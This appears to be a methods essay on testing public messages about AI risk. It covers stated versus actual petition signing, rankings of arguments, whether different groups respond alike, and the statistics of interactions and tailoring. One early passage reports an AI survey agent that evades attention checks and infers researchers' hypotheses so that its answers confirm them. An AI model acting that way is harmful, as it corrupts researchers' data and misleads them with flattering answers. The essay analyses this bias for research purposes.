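People can express concern, support or an intention without having to act on it. A participant who has just read a leaflet about AI disasters and is then asked about AI safety testing can guess which answer the campaigners want. The control group gets no hint. If participants give the answer they think is wanted, this demand effect looks the same as persuasion in the data.

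In 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five published experiments online with more than 12,000 participants, and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. If participants were trying to help, this hint should have made the measured effects larger, but it didn't. Even when Mummolo and Peterson offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, participants did not consistently provide them.

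This is good evidence that strangers filling in an online survey rarely change their answers to please the researcher. It is weaker evidence about the audience at a talk or the friends and family in Wilson's test. The hint would also have made little difference in any experiment whose purpose was already obvious to participants.

Software may be more likely than people to give survey answers that confirm a researcher's hypothesis. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys. It kept a consistent identity, wrote open-ended answers to suit its supposed level of education, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless participants and bots. It could also work out a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that confirmed it. Westwood did not show how common such answers are, but online panels pay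 for completed surveys, so people have a reason to automate them.

If a share *q* of the answers in a test come from AI agents, then:

measured effect = (1 − *q*) × effect on people + *q* × effect on the agents' answers

Suppose a leaflet raises support for safety testing by 3 points among people, and AI agents supply 10% of the answers in every group. If the agents ignore the leaflet, the campaign will measure an increase of 2.7 points, which is a small error. If they infer that the leaflet is supposed to work, and their support rises by 20 points, the campaign will measure 4.7 points. In that case, even a leaflet with no effect on people would appear to raise support by 2 points, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

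A campaign could avoid some of these problems by recording what people do. But an agent that can complete a survey can probably also complete a petition form, and a person can sign a petition just to please the researcher. Actions are more convincing evidence than answers mainly when they take time, effort or money and happen away from the survey.

### Willing to sign, and signing

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) recorded several kinds of response in one experiment. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. Everyone else read one of three statements by an invented politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The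 pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised some of both. Participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before continuing.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. At the end of the survey, they could follow a link to the petition they had chosen.

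In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign and about 3% did. Roughly 340 people signed, or about one in 14 of those who had said they would.

Some of the gap is probably due to inconvenience. Battiston and colleagues wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company didn't allow it, so people saw it only after finishing the survey. They then had to go to another website and sign in public. The researchers calculate that the same 3% of the whole population would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that would require every American to take the survey and receive the link.

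A comparison between messages can still be valid despite a gap this large. If one in 14 would-be signers follows through whichever message they read, the message that produces the most willing people also produces the most signatures. But a difference in follow-through rates can reverse the ranking. Suppose 46% of message A's readers say they will sign and 6% of those do, while 44% of message B's readers say so and 8% of those do. More of A's readers say they will sign, but only about 2.8% of its readers do, compared with 3.5% of B's.

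The statements in this experiment had different effects on different rungs. The table compares each with the control group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The balanced statement would seem to have worked if a campaign asked only about policy, but to have backfired if it asked only about the petition. The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to a warning about AI risk, had the largest effect on policy demands but did not detectably increase people's willingness to sign the petition.

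Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but the effect on a particular campaign depends on which petition people become less willing to sign. The balanced statement's effect came almost entirely from the petition in favour of promoting AI, where willingness to sign fell by 3.4 points. That drop would do little harm to a campaign for safety testing. The optimistic statement would harm such a campaign, because it mainly reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points.

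The conclusion also rests on what people said they would do. The researchers could count how many people in each group clicked the link, but they couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. Even if they could have, the groups were too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. With about 2,700 people reading each statement and 3% signing, the signing rate would have had to differ by about 1.2 percentage points, or two-fifths, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

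Battiston and colleagues also ran a follow-up, which tests of AI messages usually lack. About two months after the experiment, they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. The original effects had probably faded at least partly, but with about 750 people in each group, the second survey was more likely than not to miss effects half their original size.

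### Persuading people to sign

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, linked each signature to what the signer had seen. They ran two experiments in the United Kingdom, with 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. An AI model then spent about seven minutes trying to persuade them to sign it. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

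To sign the petition, participants had to enter their name and email address on its page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also raised the average donation to the organisation by 8 pence, out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

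At least 19.7% of the people who had a persuasive conversation in the second experiment must therefore have signed, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' study. The two studies used different petitions and different persuasion in different countries, and people in the second experiment could sign during the survey. The number of signatures depends on when and how people can sign, as well as on their willingness to act.

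The most relevant result for message tests is that a conversation's effect on support for the petition did not reliably predict its effect on signing it. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 15 versions of the conversation, combining five AI models with three kinds of instructions. The correlation between the two effects across versions was 0.05, or practically nothing. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

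If that holds generally, a campaign that chooses between two messages by their effects on support for safety testing would do no better than chance at picking the one that gets more people to sign a petition.

### How much can eight strategies show?

A correlation across 15 versions is imprecise, even with thousands of participants, because each version counts as one observation. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 versions and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. A correlation near the top of the second interval would make attitudes a very useful guide to signing.

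Chance errors in the estimates also pull a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences. The second experiment provides a rough estimate of the reliability for signing. A test for differences between the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7 on average, so about 69% of the variation was real. Even with perfectly measured attitudes, a true correlation of 0.7 would have appeared as about 0.58, which is well inside the interval.

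The first experiment was probably worse in this respect. Each version had only about 430 participants, so the standard error of each signing rate could be as high as 2.4 percentage points. The versions also seem to have had similar effects. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, only about 15% of the variation in the estimates would reflect real differences between versions, and a perfect correlation would appear as roughly 0.4.

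Attitudes are less useful for predicting which strategy will raise signing most when the strategies have similar effects. In the second experiment, the weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 points and the strongest by 23.7. The effects on support for the petition varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

The correlations alone are therefore weak evidence that attitudes and acts are unrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues have a better argument, based on one strategy. When they instructed the models to provide facts and evidence about the issue, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the first experiment, compared with 0.07 under other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the same strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16 points compared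 with an average of about 20 for the other strategies. This preregistered comparison involved thousands of people, and the gap was more than twice its standard error.

So a message full of facts can change more minds than other messages without getting more people to sign a petition, at least in a conversation with a chatbot. We don't know whether the same is true of two leaflets about AI, because the participants read no leaflets and none of the petitions concerned the dangers of advanced AI.

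Older research is more encouraging about stated answers. In 2013, Daniel O'Keefe compared results from 29 meta-analyses covering 13 ways of varying a message. On average, the same type of message was more persuasive, by about the same amount, whether researchers had measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Because these are averages over many studies, the three measures could still often give different results for a particular pair of messages.

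In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey answers with real votes in Switzerland, where some towns used to decide by secret ballot which immigrants could become citizens. Voters had received leaflets describing each applicant. The researchers showed survey participants similar descriptions and asked how they would vote. In their best survey design, the estimated effects of applicants' characteristics, such as country of origin, were on average within about 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

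The survey question in that study was nearly the same as the real decision, and a secret vote involves little effort or risk. Asking people how they would vote in a referendum on safety testing should therefore be fairly informative. How worried they say they are about AI should be a much weaker guide to who will come to a meeting.

### Opponents change their minds, supporters sign

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among people who had. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main results, but the pattern is plausible. Supporters have little reason to change their minds and may only need someone to ask them to sign, while opponents can soften considerably and still be far from willing to sign. The researchers also checked whether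 the pattern arose because supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, and report that this does not explain it.

Suppose 600 of every 1,000 readers already support safety testing. Message A wins over 30 of the other 400 but gets nobody to sign a petition. Message B wins over only 10 but gets 30 existing supporters to sign. A test that measures support would show a gain of 3 points for A and 1 point for B. A campaign fighting a referendum should print A, but one that needs signatures to force a debate in the legislature should print B, even though A did better on the test.

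Neither choice is wrong in general, so researchers who rank messages need to report which outcome they measured. This also applies to the best-known ranking of arguments about AI's harms.

### Extinction's score of 14

Social Change Lab's British trial tested 11 arguments about AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

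The original report is probably *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, a study discussed in an article listed on Reletter, a directory of newsletters. A short search found only secondary accounts of it, including a few paragraphs that Social Change Lab itself contributed to Waging Nonviolence (2026), a magazine about protest movements. None of these accounts explains how the researchers built the index or gives the raw differences between the arguments.

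Those details decide what a score of 14 means. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the results to the best argument. One simple way to do that is:

index = 100 × effect of the argument / effect of the best argument

On this version, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the argument about environmental harms. The index would be the same whether the two arguments made 2% and 14% more people willing to act, or 0.2% and 1.4%. The choice of argument should matter to a campaign in the first case, but would hardly matter in the second.

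Researchers can also build an index by giving the worst argument 0 and the best 100 on each of several questions, then averaging the scores. An argument that came last on most but not all of the questions could score 14. Like a MaxDiff ranking, this index wouldn't show whether any argument did better than saying nothing.

Chance can produce a wide spread on an index like this. If each of the 3,467 participants read one of the 11 arguments, each argument had about 315 readers. With a quarter of them signing the petition, the standard error of each argument's signing rate would be about 2.4 percentage points. Even if all the arguments were equally good, the highest signing rate would exceed the lowest by nearly 8 points on average, and an index scaled to the top argument would still give that argument a score of 100.

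The accounts give only one signing rate, 25% for the whole trial, so they don't show whether readers of the environmental argument signed more often than readers of the extinction argument. A petition at the end of a survey about AI's harms might have drawn nearly as many signatures whichever argument people had read. Social Change Lab had planned to measure both intentions and actions. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where people seek grants for projects, it also warned that messages that work in controlled settings might not mobilize people in the real world.

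Secondhand accounts also describe the trial's results differently. Social Change Lab writes that job displacement "ranked much lower" than environmental harms. AI researcher Andrew Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) describes what seems to be the same study and lists job loss among the messages that motivate people to act. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an argument that scores 58 out of 100 can increase willingness to act, but by much less than the best argument does.

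The most effective argument may also depend on whether the aim is alarm or action. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest, mentions Social Change Lab research that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The report doesn't say whether this finding came from the same trial. Still, based on these results, a campaign would have picked weapons to raise alarm and the environment to prompt action.

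Prothest turnout and email campaigns are weak confirmation of survey results. About 300 people came to that London protest at its peak, and PauseAI, which campaigns on existential risk, helped to organise it. According to Waging Nonviolence, Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. These numbers are hard to compare because sending an email is easier than marching, and the council had the power to grant what the residents wanted. The protest also wasn't only about extinction. Another group, Pull the Plug, jointly organised it, and Transformer reports that people there often brought up data centres and water.

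### Angry people and people made angry

Social Change Lab also reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. Campaigners might conclude that they should make readers angry.

The researchers randomly assigned which argument each reader saw, but not who became angry, so angry and calm readers may have differed from the start. Suppose 400 of 1,000 readers already distrust AI companies. Of these, 70% feel angry after reading, and 40% sign a petition whether they feel angry or not. Of the other 600, 20% feel angry and 10% sign, again regardless of anger. Overall, 31% of the angry readers sign, compared with 16% of the rest, even though anger has no effect on signing. The gap arises because readers who distrust AI companies are more likely both to feel angry and to sign.

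A decision to act may also come before the reported feeling and shape it. Someone who has just agreed to sign a petition may describe their feelings as anger because anger fits that decision.

Researchers could test whether anger causes action by giving two random groups the same facts about AI, worded calmly for one group and to provoke anger in the other. If the second group got angrier and more of them signed, anger would be a plausible cause, though the angrier wording might also have made the harm seem worse. Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment came fairly close to this. One of the eight strategies the AI model used was meant to arouse empathy and moral outrage. That strategy increased signing, but by less than the 21.2 points gained by having people plan when, where and how they would act. Because it targeted empathy as well as outrage, the result can't isolate the effect of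 anger. It does suggest that provoking an emotion is one of several ways to get signatures, and not obviously the best.

### What it costs to count signatures

A campaign that cares about what people do could measure it directly, but it would need a very large sample. Few people act, so even a large relative effect is a tiny difference in percentage points. If 3.0% of people would sign without the leaflet and 3.3% sign after reading it, the leaflet has raised signing by a tenth, or 0.3 percentage points. The campaign would need about 53,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, by the sample-size formula used for the two leaflets.

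The table shows the same calculation for other outcomes. In each row, the message raises the outcome by a tenth. The 43% and 3% come from Battiston and colleagues' study and the 25% from Social Change Lab's trial, while the figure for a meeting is a guess.

| Outcome | Without the message | With the message | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they would sign | 43% | 47.3% | 2,100 |
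| Sign during the survey | 25% | 27.5% | 4,900 |
| Sign on another website afterwards | 3% | 3.3% | 53,000 |
| Attend a public meeting | 0.3% | 0.33% | 547,000 |

At $2.50 per participant, testing whether one leaflet gets people to sign on another website would cost about $265,000, including a control group. Testing its effect on intentions would cost about $10,500. This difference largely explains why researchers ask people what they would do.

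A campaign can test behavior more cheaply by choosing an easier act, such as signing a petition during the survey, or by recruiting only people who already support safety testing, since they are more likely to sign. If it did both, it would learn which leaflet gets supporters to sign. That is more useful than knowing which leaflet people say would move them, but somebody who signs because the page is already open may still not come to a meeting.

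## Do the same messages move different groups alike?

A campaign that tests its leaflets only on existing supporters, or on a sample with too many graduates, has to guess how everyone else would respond. How much a group supports a policy is separate from how much a message changes that support. Groups often disagree about an issue, but they don't necessarily need different arguments, though campaigners tend to conclude that they do.

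### Two lines on a chart

Suppose 70% of Democrats who read nothing support mandatory safety testing, compared with 73% of those who read message A. Among Republicans, the figures are 50% and 53%. On a chart, the change in each party would appear as a rising line, and the two lines would be parallel. The 20-point gap between them is the disagreement that existed before anyone read the message, and their slope is the message's effect, 3 points in both parties. If the sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, total support rises from 60% to 63%, as in the campaign's test.

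An average effect of 3 points could also come from one party alone. If Democrats rose from 70% to 76% and Republicans stayed at 50%, the average across the two parties would still rise by 3 points.

It is easy to mistake the height of a line for its slope. A campaign that looks only at its readers will see 73% support among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, and may decide that message A works on Democrats but not on Republicans. To find out, it has to split the control group by party too:

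difference in response = (Democratic readers − Democratic control group) − (Republican readers − Republican control group)

On the first chart this is 3 − 3, or zero. On the second it is 6 − 0, or 6 points.

### New adverts every week

Researchers have often found that political adverts have small average effects. One explanation is that the averages hide large differences, because an advert that wins over one group and repels another will seem to do nothing. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this explanation during the 2016 American presidential election. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed current campaign adverts to a national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people, with a car insurance advert for the control group. In total, they ran 59 experiments on 49 adverts, with 34,000 participants.

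On average, an advert moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The table shows how much the effect on voting intentions differed by receiver, context, message and sender. The intervals are calculated from the researchers' standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in effect | 95% interval |
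|---|---|---|
| Democrats minus Republicans | 1.1 points | −0.9 to 3.1 |
| Independents minus Republicans | 0.9 points | −3.0 to 4.8 |
| Battleground states minus other states | −1.7 points | −3.7 to 0.3 |
| Attack adverts minus promotional adverts | 2.8 points | −0.3 to 5.9 |
| Outside groups' adverts minus campaigns' own | −2.3 points | −4.8 to 0.2 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck conclude that effects are small in every setting they examined. That seems right in absolute terms, since the intervals exclude differences of more than about 6 points, but the evidence is much weaker in relative terms. Every estimate in the table is larger than the average effect of 0.7 points, so an advert could have several times as much effect on one party as on the other without contradicting these results. The adverts' true effects may also have varied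 a good deal between experiments. The researchers estimate a standard deviation of about 2 points, although they couldn't rule out zero.

The pattern had one fairly clear exception. Adverts favouring the Democratic side moved Democrats' voting intentions by 2.7 points in the intended direction. Adverts favouring the Republican side moved them by an estimated 2.3 points in the wrong direction, though that could be chance. Republicans responded little to either. A formal test also rejected the idea that adverts changed opinions of the candidates equally across party and state groups. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that the same test for voting intentions gave a *p*-value of 0.0961, which the article misprinted as 0.96.

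The repeated design also shows how selective publication can make messages seem to vary more in their effects than they do. A few of the weekly experiments gave large results, including one of about −0.5 points on the five-point scale in May and one above 0.4 in the autumn. If journals had published only the statistically significant weeks, theorists might have tried to explain what was special about those adverts or audiences.

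### What Coppock means by parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) extends the argument from adverts to political information in general. It claims that people on both sides of an issue change their minds in the direction of the information they receive, by roughly similar amounts. A 2021 draft of the book lists 23 survey experiments on subjects including gun control, free trade, immigration, drone strikes and income inequality. Coppock ran some of these with colleagues, repeated others on new samples and reanalysed the rest.

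In the opinion-piece experiment where half the effect remained after ten days, both Democrats and Republicans who read Senator Rand Paul's article in favour of a flat tax became more favourable to the tax, by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. The parties started more than a point apart and remained about that far apart.

In a 2019 draft, Coppock distinguishes a strong form of the claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, that it never moves groups in opposite directions. Coppock says the strong form is trivially easy to disprove, because a large enough experiment will find some difference. The book defends the weak form most firmly. A campaign comparing leaflets needs to know how similar the groups' responses are, a question that falls between the two forms and whose answer depends partly on the scale.

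Coppock gives the example of same-sex marriage. Between 2001 and 2017, support rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, but Republican support grew more relative to its starting level (90% against 70%). Which party moved more therefore depends on the measure. These polls also can't show how people responded to any particular message, because the parties may have heard different things and some people changed party.

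The choice between measuring effects in odds or percentage points matters most when nearly everyone in a group already agrees. Suppose message A multiplies the odds of supporting safety testing by 1.16 in every group. Support would rise by 3.7 points in a group that started at 50%, by 3.0 points in one at 70%, and by only 1.3 points in one at 90%. A campaign that tested the message on the 90% group would underestimate its effect on the public, even though that group was no harder to persuade.

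### Evidence people don't want to hear

The main challenge to the idea that the same messages move different groups alike comes from older research on backlash, in which people who see unwelcome evidence become surer of what they already thought. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students the same mixed evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more supportive, and opponents reported becoming more opposed.

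Coppock argues that findings like this come from weak designs. The students reported how their own views had changed, which people do badly, as the case of the Minnesota legislator showed. All of them also saw evidence on both sides, so the researchers couldn't compare them with students who had seen evidence on only one side or no evidence.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, redesigned the experiment to randomly assign the evidence each participant saw. They estimate that replacing two studies against the death penalty with two in favour would raise support for it by 0.68 scale points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The effect among opponents was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign of backlash but doesn't show that opponents moved at all.

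Their minimum wage experiment is more informative. The table shows the effects on support for raising the minimum wage, using the corrected figures from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* because the published article contained the wrong table.

| Information shown | Opponents | Moderates | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of a raise | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Against a raise | −0.13 | −0.66 | −0.48 |

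Every group moved in the direction of the information, but by different amounts. Arguments for a raise had more than twice as much effect on opponents as on proponents, and arguments against it had little effect on opponents. This could be because opponents had more room to move up the scale and less room to move down. Without any information, they averaged about 3, while proponents averaged about 6.3. Opponents may also have heard fewer of the arguments for a raise before the study.

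Guess and Coppock's third experiment, on gun control, also found no backlash, even though it took place soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when strong feelings might have been expected. Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* tested corrections of false beliefs on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. The issues included polarized ones of the kind that had produced a backfire in an earlier study, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them.

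People probably believe in backlash partly because they confuse disliking a message with resisting it. Coppock points out that an argument can make people angry at whoever makes it and still shift their views a little. Angry replies to a leaflet about AI disasters are therefore poor evidence that it has backfired.

The absence of backlash doesn't prove that people weigh evidence fairly. In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a discussion of the book by five political scientists, Andrew Little argues that people who want to protect a belief often discount new information without moving in the opposite direction. On that view, one group could move half as far as another because it discounts the message, even though neither group shows a backlash.

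### The same experiment on two samples

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared the results of 27 survey experiments that researchers had run twice, once on a nationally representative sample and once on paid workers from Mechanical Turk. Those workers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans overall, yet the average effects were usually similar in the two samples. Either groups respond alike, or they respond differently in ways that have little to do with who works on Mechanical Turk.

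To decide between these explanations, the researchers estimated effects for up to 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. The effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons of the same group across the two samples. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences are probably real. But in no comparison were the two effects both significant and in opposite directions.

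Comparing groups within each experiment tells us more. If graduates responded more strongly than other people to a message, they should have done so in both samples. But the groups with larger effects in one sample were mostly not those with larger effects in the other, and most groups' effects were close to the overall average. The researchers conclude that people respond similarly and that many published differences between groups are suspect.

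That conclusion is reasonable, but differences too small for these samples to detect would have produced the same pattern. The article's abstract mentions 101,745 survey responses, but *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that the analyses used 69,599 observations. That is an average of about 1,300 for each of the 54 experiments, before they are divided into groups. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix acknowledge that larger samples would reveal more differences, but argue that any difference that takes so large a sample to detect can't be very large.

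### Four times the sample, or sixteen

Statisticians call a difference in response between groups an interaction. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why interactions are hard to measure.

Suppose *N* people take part in a test, half of them women, and half of each sex read message A. If σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, the standard errors are:

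overall effect: √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

difference between women and men: √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each based on half the sample. The difference in effect between women and men combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a test needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall effect, and 16 times as many to detect one half as large.

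The campaign needed about 8,200 people in total to detect message A's 3-point effect with 80% power. The table shows how many it would need to detect a difference in the effect between women and men if the average effect is still 3 points.

| Effect on women | Effect on men | Difference | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0 points | 6 points | 8,200 |
| 4.5 points | 1.5 points | 3 points | 33,000 |
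| 3.75 points | 2.25 points | 1.5 points | 131,000 |

At $2.50 per participant, the last test would cost about $328,000. Gelman considers a difference of that size a sensible default, because even an effect that is fairly stable across groups will vary somewhat. If a group makes up a share *f* of the sample, the standard error of the difference is 1/√(*f*(1 − *f*)) times that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people when the group is half the sample, and 11 times as many when it is a tenth.

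With only 8,200 people, the campaign would have about a 10% chance of detecting the 1.5-point difference. If it got a significant result, the estimate would average about 5 points, more than three times the true difference. A study reporting that women respond far more strongly than men may therefore be one of the roughly 10% that reach significance by chance, with an exaggerated estimate.

The campaign's actual test, with 1,000 people in each group, could show almost nothing about whether men and women respond differently. Suppose it found that message A raised support by 6.5 points among women and lowered it by 0.5 points among men. Only the effect on women would be statistically significant, and the campaign might announce that the leaflet works only on women. But the 7-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it is not significant. According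 to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, this mistake is one of the two most likely reasons why so many studies seem to find interactions. The other is that researchers try one way of dividing the sample after another until they find a significant difference. Even if groups respond alike, a campaign that checks ten independent divisions has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

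By the same arithmetic, findings of similarity are also uncertain. If the campaign had found identical effects of 3 points in women and men, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from about −8.5 to 8.5 points. Pooling helps because errors in separate experiments partly cancel. Pooling the 59 advertising experiments cut the standard error for the difference between Democrats and Republicans to 1 point, which was small enough to rule out a gap of more than about 3 points. No single week's data could have done that.

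### If effects are small everywhere

When a message has a small average effect, its effects on different groups are unlikely to differ much unless it puts some people off. Voters in 2016 may have responded alike only because hardly anyone was still open to persuasion about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Adverts in the Swayable archive had larger effects in less prominent races. If messages about AI also have larger effects than presidential adverts, groups could differ by more percentage points even if the ratio between their effects stayed the same. An average effect of 1 point might be 1.2 points in one party and 0.8 in the other, while an average of 10 points with the same ratio would be 12 and 8.

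The flat-tax experiment is the best reply to this objection. The article changed opinions considerably, and members of both parties still moved by similar amounts. However, the experiment had only about 1,000 people, too few to tell whether one party moved somewhat more than the other.

### Traits nobody measured

People may respond alike across age, sex and party but differently across traits that surveys left out. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck did not measure personality, moral values, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys. For AI, the important traits could be how much people already know about the technology or how far they trust the companies that make it. Prior support did matter in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the conversations changed opponents' attitudes and got supporters to sign.

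Averages can also hide differences between groups in real campaigns. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on mobilization but affected particular groups differently.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix reply that they found so little variation across the traits they measured that they doubt there is much across others. That is suggestive at best, since for some subjects other traits were more likely to matter than age and party.

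Researchers can check for large differences in how people respond to a message without knowing which trait causes them. Suppose people rate their support for safety testing from 1 to 7, and the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. If message A moves a random half of readers up by a point and the other half down by a point, the average won't change, but the standard deviation will rise to 1.8. With 1,000 people per group, researchers would easily detect that rise. They would miss it if the movements were only 0.2 points each way, because the standard deviation would rise to just 1.51. Guess and Coppock consider this check only partly informative. It can fail if the people who move up are those who started low, because the answers then bunch together. It is also useless for a yes-or-no question, where the percentage answering yes determines the spread.

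### A party's name on the leaflet

*Persuasion in Parallel* concerns arguments and evidence, and Coppock sets aside party cues, which tell people where their own side stands. Guess and Coppock note research in which the same party cue moved supporters of one party towards a policy and supporters of the other away from it. If message A carried a Democratic senator's signature, the two lines on the chart could slope in opposite directions even though the argument was unchanged.

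John Sides, one of the five political scientists who discussed the book, asked how common cue-free messages are. Eunji Kim thought most persuasive messages in today's media contain cues. If Kim is right, parallel persuasion describes how people respond to a leaflet in a survey better than how they respond to public debate. That might help explain why attitudes to abortion have divided along party lines since the 1980s while support for same-sex marriage rose in both parties.

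Little's partial answer was that once people know where their party stands, hearing it again should not add much, but a new argument can still give them something to consider. So arguments may keep moving both sides even after party cues have moved them further apart. A campaign could test this by randomly adding a Democratic signature, a Republican signature or none to the same leaflet.

### Readers outside the United States

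Nearly all of this evidence comes from American adults answering online surveys, and none of the experiments was about AI risk. The two-sample study shows that results often hold even when the participants are very different, but both samples lived in the same country, with the same political parties and much the same news. A British audience would have different parties and news, and might already be more or less familiar with message A's argument.

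A British campaign can reasonably start by assuming that message A will move most groups of readers in the same direction. It has much less reason to assume that the effect will be the 3 points measured in America. Running the same leaflet and question on samples in both countries would test whether the effects match, but that comparison also means estimating an interaction. If the effect were 3 points in one country and 1.5 in the other, detecting the difference would take about 66,000 people in each country.

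## Do audiences need their own AI risk messages?

Even if a message affects two groups by different amounts, it may still be the best message for both. Campaign advisers often recommend tailoring, or giving different audiences different messages. Microtargeting, the most elaborate form of tailoring, uses data about individuals to choose what each of them sees. Tailoring costs more than giving everyone the same message, because the campaign has to write more messages, test them on more people and track who should get which.

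### What tailoring has to assume

For tailoring to be worth the trouble, four things have to be true:

1. Groups respond differently to the same message.
2. They differ enough that the best message for one group is not the best for another.
3. A test can show which message is best for each group.
4. The campaign can deliver each message to the people it suits.

People who recommend tailoring often show only that groups differ, but the case for tailoring depends much more on whether the best message changes from group to group. Suppose half the public are parents. The table gives two invented cases, with effects on support for mandatory safety testing in percentage points.

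| Case | Message | Parents | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Same winner | B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Different winners | A | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Different winners | B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the case with the same winner, message A beats message B among both parents and other people, so a campaign with these two leaflets can't do better than to send everyone A. Parents respond to A three times as strongly as other people do, but that difference alone is no reason to send them a different leaflet.

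In the case with different winners, the groups are much more alike, yet tailoring helps. Sending either leaflet to everyone raises support by 2.5 points. Sending B to parents and A to everyone else raises it by 3 points, a gain of half a point. In general:

gain from tailoring = average effect if each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

If parents were only a fifth of the public, sending everyone A would raise support by 2.8 points, and tailoring would add just 0.2.

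To gain the full half point, the campaign has to know which leaflet suits which group. If it tested each leaflet on 1,000 readers, half of them parents, it would pick the right one for a given group about 63% of the time. Tailoring based on that test would raise support by 2.63 points on average, so the expected gain from tailoring is 0.13 points instead of 0.5. A conclusive test of a 1-point gap takes about 74,000 people, as before, so the campaign would need about 148,000 to cover both groups.

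Tailoring messages based on a small test can also do harm. Suppose leaflet A raises support by 3 points in every group and leaflet B by 2. A campaign that uses the whole sample to choose one leaflet can expect to gain 2.68 points. Dividing the same sample into ten groups and choosing a leaflet for each lowers the expected gain to 2.56, because with fewer people in each comparison, the campaign will more often choose B by chance.

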